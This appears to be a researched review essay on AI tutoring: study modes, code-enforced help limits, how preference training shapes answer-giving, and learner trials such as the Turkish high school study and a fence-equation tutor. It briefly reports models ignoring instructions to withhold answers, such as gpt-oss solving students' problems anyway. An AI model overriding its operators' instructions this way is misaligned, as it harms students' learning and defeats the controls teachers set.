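Commercial assistants now offer study modes, which guide a student through a problem instead of solving it. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's study mode in July 2025, it said the mode ran on special instructions written with teachers and other experts. Google drew on LearnLM for Guided Learning, its equivalent in Gemini. Instructions let the same model give one user a hint and another the answer, depending on what each wants.

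Students can press a tutor until it gives them the answer. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) found prompts too unreliable for a university programming course and instead uses ordinary code outside the model to limit how much help the tutor gives. This code sets a maximum level of help based on the student's record, from encouragement up to a full solution. Students can't raise the limit by arguing because the code doesn't process their messages. A second program removes solution code from the tutor's replies, and another language model checks risky replies.

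The system met all of its targets in tests with scripted students, but Pisan hasn't yet measured what real students learn. One target limits how often the system blocks or rewrites legitimate help, because a student who gets too little help may switch to an ordinary chatbot.

### How far preference training is to blame

General models may give answers too readily because raters reward them for it. In *CSTutorBench* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss kept solving students' programming problems despite instructions to withhold the answer. The paper calls this a "helpfulness compulsion" that RLHF-style training probably reinforced, but it doesn't test that explanation.

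Sonkar and colleagues came closer to a test. They found the first point in each conversation where the GPT-4 tutor had given a hint, and had GPT-4 write a direct solution for the same point. They measured each model's perplexity on the two replies. Perplexity is low when a model assigns a text high probability, so the solution's perplexity divided by the hint's is above 1 for a model that favours hints.

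| Model | Before teaching data | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.01 | 1.38 | 1.44 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.98 | 2.67 | 2.95 |
| Zephyr 7B | 1.02 | 6.65 | 8.61 |

Sonkar and colleagues write that the models they started from were more inclined to give direct solutions, but their figures show almost no inclination either way. All three models had already been trained to follow instructions, and Zephyr had also been through DPO on general chat preferences. If general preference training creates a strong habit of answering directly, that habit should have appeared in Zephyr's results. However, perplexity on GPT-4's text is an indirect measure, and a model might still give direct solutions when it writes its own replies.

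Training on the teaching data made all three models favour hints, but DPO contributed only a little to this. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for about nine-tenths of the change in each model, measured on a logarithmic scale. Preference training on teaching data can also fail. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained their tutor with multi-turn DPO on conversations that judges had accepted or rejected, and the share of conversations in which it gave away the solution rose from 29.3% to 35.6%.

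Training models to solve problems is another possible cause. Qwen2.5-Math was by far the worst teacher in MathTutorBench, and in *CSTutorBench* a Qwen model specialised in code scored 52%, while two general Qwen models scored 78% and 79%. The specialised models differ from general ones in several ways, so these comparisons can't isolate the cause. The run with λ = 0 is stronger evidence because it trained one model with a known reward and produced the habit without any rater.

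Preference training thus seems able to push a model towards answers or towards hints, depending on which replies are marked as preferred in the training pairs. The question put to raters therefore matters more than the choice between RLHF and DPO. Petukhova and Kochmar's annotators, who judged tutoring replies, often chose the partial one, while NVIDIA instructed raters for HelpSteer3 to reward replies that finish the task. But the two groups judged different replies to different prompts, and nobody in these studies trained the same model twice with only the rater instructions changed.

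## Trials with learners and other users

Raters are right to favour complete, confident answers if those answers serve people well. Trials with learners and other users can test whether they do by measuring what people know or believe after using an assistant. These trials vary how the assistant answers, usually by changing its instructions, without changing its reward model or the rest of its training. They can therefore show whether a kind of answer harms the people who receive it, but not whether human preferences produced that kind of answer.

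### Two chatbots in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial. In autumn 2023, nearly a thousand students in grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute maths sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without books, notes or laptops. Each exam problem used the same concept as one of the practice problems, and the practice and the exam both counted towards students' grades.

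Only the practice period differed between classes. Some classes had just their textbook and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a ChatGPT-like interface that prompted GPT-4 to tutor the student and follow the student's instructions carefully. The rest had GPT Tutor, which prompted the same model to give hints, ask what the student had tried and never provide the full solution.

This table is based on estimates from the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. Each chatbot row shows the average score of the classes without a chatbot plus the estimated effect.

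| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The exam loss was 5.4 points out of 100, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The margin of error is about four points either way, so the true loss could be small or nearly twice the estimate.

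GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but had almost no effect on exam scores. Its hints avoided the harm, but students learned no more than they did with a textbook. Both chatbots also narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger students during practice, but not in the exam. A developer who rewarded a tutor for the problems students solved with its help would have rated both chatbots well above the textbook.

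### Copied answers and wrong answers

The researchers asked GPT Base "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, and it was right only 51% of the time. Students might therefore have done badly in the exam because the chatbot taught them wrong methods, not because it did their work for them.

The evidence mostly suggests that students copied GPT Base's answers. When GPT Base tended to use a wrong method on a practice problem, students' practice scores dropped sharply, but the researchers found no clear further drop on the matching exam problem. Arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as wrong methods did, even though high school students should find arithmetic errors easier to catch.

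Students' messages fit this explanation. In the fourth session, students asked GPT Base for the answer in 36% of first messages and repeated the question in 26%. By then, the most common first message to GPT Tutor was an attempt at the answer (24%).

The effect of a chatbot that made no mistakes is less clear, which matters because current models get far fewer school maths problems wrong. The researchers' regression implies that an error-free GPT Base would still have lowered exam scores by 3.5 points, about two-thirds of the full effect. But the standard error is 2.7 points, so the estimated drop could be due to chance.

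GPT Tutor was less willing to give answers than the other chatbot, but its prompt also contained the correct solution, common mistakes and teachers' advice on how to respond to them. This extra material probably explains much of its advantage during practice, and it means the trial can't isolate the effect of withholding the answer. The trial does show that one model, with the same preference training, can do harm or avoid it depending on its instructions.

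### What the students believed

After each exam, the students answered a short survey. Those who had used GPT Base scored lower than students without a chatbot, but did not think they had learned less or performed worse. Those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam than students without it, although they had not.

The students didn't seem to resent GPT Tutor for limiting its help. They rated the practice session as more useful than students without a chatbot did. The survey also asked how many minutes of exam time students would give up to have the AI's help. GPT Tutor's users offered 3.7 minutes more than the control group, and GPT Base's users 2.2 more.

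GPT Tutor may have been popular because it was right more often, so its popularity isn't clear evidence that students like hints. The results do show that students' approval was a poor guide to learning. If thumbs-up ratings had followed the students' beliefs, a developer could not have told from them that GPT Base was lowering exam scores.

### Questions after every mistake

Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, tested a tutor that intervened after every mistake, whereas GPT Tutor helped students only when they asked. They recruited 400 adults in the United States who had failed a screening question about fencing a field beside a river. The participants then practised writing equations for three other fences. In one problem, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard with a 10-foot gate in one side, so the equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

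After each attempt, participants got one of four kinds of feedback:

- The correct equation alone.
- The equation with a general explanation and a diagram.
- The same explanation with two or three sentences about the participant's own mistake, written by Gemini 3.5 Flash.
- A chat in which Gemini asked questions to guide the participant to the equation, and revealed it only if six replies hadn't been enough.

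One participant in the chat condition had written x + 2y = 500. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, then how the gate changed the amount of fencing. When the participant removed a whole side, the tutor asked whether the gate took up all of it, and the participant's next attempt was correct.

The table gives the average results. The test score covers harder versions of the three practice problems, and the ratings use a scale from 1 to 6.

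| Feedback | Test score | Minutes of practice | Frustration | Interest | Felt prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct equation | 41% | 6.8 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| General explanation | 48% | 6.8 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Personal explanation | 42% | 7.3 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Guiding questions | 54% | 13.3 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

The questions took longer than the explanations, as Asher and colleagues had predicted. Contrary to their other predictions, the questions did not feel more demanding, and they taught more. Participants who got questions scored nine points (0.24 standard deviations) higher than the average of the two explanation groups.

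The result was modest, with a lead of about six points over the general explanation alone, and it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048). The questions gave no advantage on a problem like the screening question or on a harder one that combined several skills. They also took nearly twice as long, and people in the other groups might have caught up if they had spent the extra time practising. The test followed immediately, so nobody knows how much participants remembered a week later.

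The effects on how people felt were larger, and they suggest that people don't always dislike help that makes them work. Compared with the explanation groups, participants who got questions were less frustrated (by 0.39 standard deviations), more interested (0.38) and more convinced that they had learned (0.52). They also found the session less draining, especially those who had known least at the start.

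One reason may be that the tutor's questions usually helped participants correct their mistakes, bringing them to the correct equation after 131 of their 206 errors. Participants who corrected more of their errors were less frustrated and scored higher, but this is a correlation, and more capable participants may have done better on every measure. The tutor was also warm, with replies such as "Spot on!", and Asher and colleagues can't rule out that its tone made people like it.

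Among the three kinds of feedback without a chat, participants rated the correct equation 4.2 out of 6 for helpfulness, the general explanation 4.4 and the personal explanation 4.8. The personal explanation was the fullest of the three, yet those who got it scored 42%, almost the same as those who saw only the equation. The difference in rating between the two explanations narrowly missed significance, but its direction is consistent with a length bias, since participants found the fuller text more helpful without measurably learning more from it.

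### When learning feels like failing

A classroom experiment found that students felt they had learned less in the class where they had learned more. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) taught two physics topics to 149 Harvard students. Each student learned one topic from a polished lecture and the other in an active class, where students tried the problems in small groups before the instructor explained them. The handouts and solutions were identical.

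Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on a 12-question test after the active class than after a lecture, but rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning* recounts that some students interviewed called the active class "disjointed" and worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. A fluent lecture is easy to follow, and students can mistake that ease for understanding.

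If felt learning is normally distributed, a gap of this size means that a randomly chosen student from the lecture would report more learning than one from the active class about 65% of the time. If a developer treated such reports as preferences between the two teaching styles, training could strongly favour the lecture, even though students learned less from it. Under the idealised formula for KL-penalised training, a model that began with an even mix would choose the lecture style about 96% of the time at an optimisation strength of k = 5.

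The same calculation for Asher and colleagues' experiment gives 64% in favour of the guiding questions, so training would push the model almost as hard in the other direction. Whether learners' reports are a safe training signal therefore depends on why the better teaching feels better or worse to them.

Several differences between the two experiments could explain the contrast. The adults online corrected most of their own mistakes with help, while the Harvard students had to share an instructor. The alternatives also differed, since a few lines of text on a screen are easier to outperform than a lecture by a skilled lecturer. The Harvard students were also used to a particular style of teaching before the experiment changed it in the twelfth week of the course.

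Results from other classrooms are also mixed. In a randomised crossover trial, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, medical students felt they learned more from active teaching than from lectures. The paper's explanation is that more advanced students may judge their own learning better. That wouldn't explain the result for the adults who practised fence equations, who were all beginners. In a survey reported in *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. This was not an experiment, so the courses may have differed in other ways.

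None of these studies asked learners to choose between two replies. Participants in the fence study gave their ratings after the tutor had led most of them to an answer. A rater who saw only the tutor's first question wouldn't know whether the learner reached an answer. Learners could therefore prefer a whole session of hints even if raters judging each hint separately would reject it.

### Students who go around the hints

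Students can't learn from a tutor's questions if they ignore them. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two years. According to Asher and colleagues' summary of the trial, nearly every student tried Khanmigo, but when a session included mistakes, students turned to it just 17% of the time. About one in seven of their messages (14.5%) asked something about the maths or showed any reasoning.

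Test scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about as much as with Khan Academy's ordinary exercises. The trial did not compare hints with direct answers, so it provides little evidence about which style is better. It suggests that a hint-giving tutor depends on students engaging with it. In the fence experiment, that engagement was largely automatic because the chat opened after every attempt.

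In *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured how students engaged with tutors' scaffolding in more than 9,000 conversations from nine datasets. GPT-5 mini scored each turn on how much scaffolding the tutor gave and how far the student took it up. Uptake scores run from −1, where the student sets the agenda, to +1, where the student follows the tutor's agenda. For example, a student who answers the tutor's question scores high, while one who ignores it and demands the solution scores low.

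| Source of the conversations | Average uptake, by dataset |
|---|---|
| Tutoring benchmarks | 0.59 to 0.80 |
| Deployed chatbots told to scaffold | 0.30 to 0.68 |
| Deployed chatbots without that instruction | −0.07 to −0.02 |

Even the middle row may overstate uptake, because its highest figure, 0.68, comes from a Khan Academy collection of hand-picked examples of effective use. The other two chatbots in that row, one for English writing and one for science and engineering, had uptake of 0.36 and 0.30. In one conversation, the science chatbot kept asking guiding questions until the student demanded the answer, which it then gave.

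Among the chatbots told to scaffold, conversations with more scaffolding had somewhat higher uptake, but the correlation was only 0.35, so too little scaffolding doesn't fully explain low uptake. The scores are approximate, since two people who checked a sample agreed with 79% of the uptake ratings.

Some of the benchmarks use simulated students, who may be unusually cooperative, but uptake was 0.76 in one where real students talked to human tutors. Neagu and colleagues suggest that students can ignore a chatbot's question without seeming rude, which is harder with a person. The result from that benchmark is consistent with this explanation, although its students were younger than most of the chatbots' users and the tutor began each conversation.

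This is a problem for the tutors described in the previous section, because developers trained and tested many of them on cooperative students. For example, MathDial, which supplied training pairs for MathTutorBench's reward model, has an uptake of 0.75. A question that works well with the students in MathDial may fail with a student who wants to finish an assignment.

Neagu and colleagues don't regard all such behaviour as harmful. A student who has been stuck for hours may need a direct answer, and one who changes the subject may know exactly what they don't understand. Without test scores, they can't distinguish these students from those who just want someone else to do the work. In Bastani and colleagues' trial, students who could get answers on demand did worse on average in the exam that followed.

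### Longer explanations and misplaced trust

Many people use an assistant to find out whether something is true or what to do, rather than to learn a skill. The danger for them is trusting a wrong answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had people read models' answers and explanations and estimate how likely each answer was to be right.

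People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made people even more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. Steyvers calls the difference between what models know and what people think they know the "calibration gap", according to his university, UC Irvine (2025).

A hypothetical example shows why a general rise in readers' confidence does harm. Suppose a reader checks any answer that seems less than 70% likely to be right. If longer explanations raise every estimate by ten percentage points without helping the reader tell right answers from wrong ones, the reader stops checking the answers that used to seem 60% to 70% likely, including the wrong ones.

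This finding could also explain why raters prefer long answers. If length makes an answer seem more likely to be correct, even raters who try to reward accuracy will favour longer answers. This link to preference data is an inference, because the participants estimated accuracy rather than choosing between answers.

Steyvers and colleagues narrowed the gap by rewording the explanations to reflect how confident the model was. People's estimates then came closer to the truth, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

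### Hedges and people's own decisions

*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hedges change what people decide. In the study, 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers opened with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but", participants trusted it less, agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

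The improvement seems to have come from people accepting fewer of the engine's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Hedges also made people more careful in the trivia game and the puzzle task described earlier, and this result extends that finding to questions where a mistake could matter. It also suggests that catering to the raters' mild dislike of hedges could lead people to accept more wrong answers.

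But hedging correct answers can do harm, as it did in the trivia game, so these results support hedging doubtful answers rather than all answers.

### Ready-made summaries

Complete answers can have drawbacks even when users aren't solving a problem. Melumad and her colleagues randomly assigned people to learn about a topic with either a chatbot or an ordinary web search, then asked them to write advice to a friend. The research consisted of seven studies with more than 10,000 participants, according to Futurism's *Machine "Learning"*. People who had used a chatbot wrote shorter and more generic advice.

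A web search might simply turn up more varied facts, so the researchers ran another experiment in which both groups saw the same facts. In a further experiment, everyone used Google, but some people read its AI-written overview while others worked from the standard results. The researchers explain in PsyPost's *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* that people who received a finished summary still gained shallower knowledge than those who put the information together themselves.

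This resembles the copying in the Turkish classrooms, because in both cases the assistant did the part of the work that people would have learned from. But the evidence is less direct, because advice to a friend is not a test of knowledge, and short advice can be good. The study also compared a summary with a set of links, rather than a chatbot that gave the whole answer with one that gave part of it. Shallow knowledge may be enough for someone who only wants to know which vegetables to plant in April.
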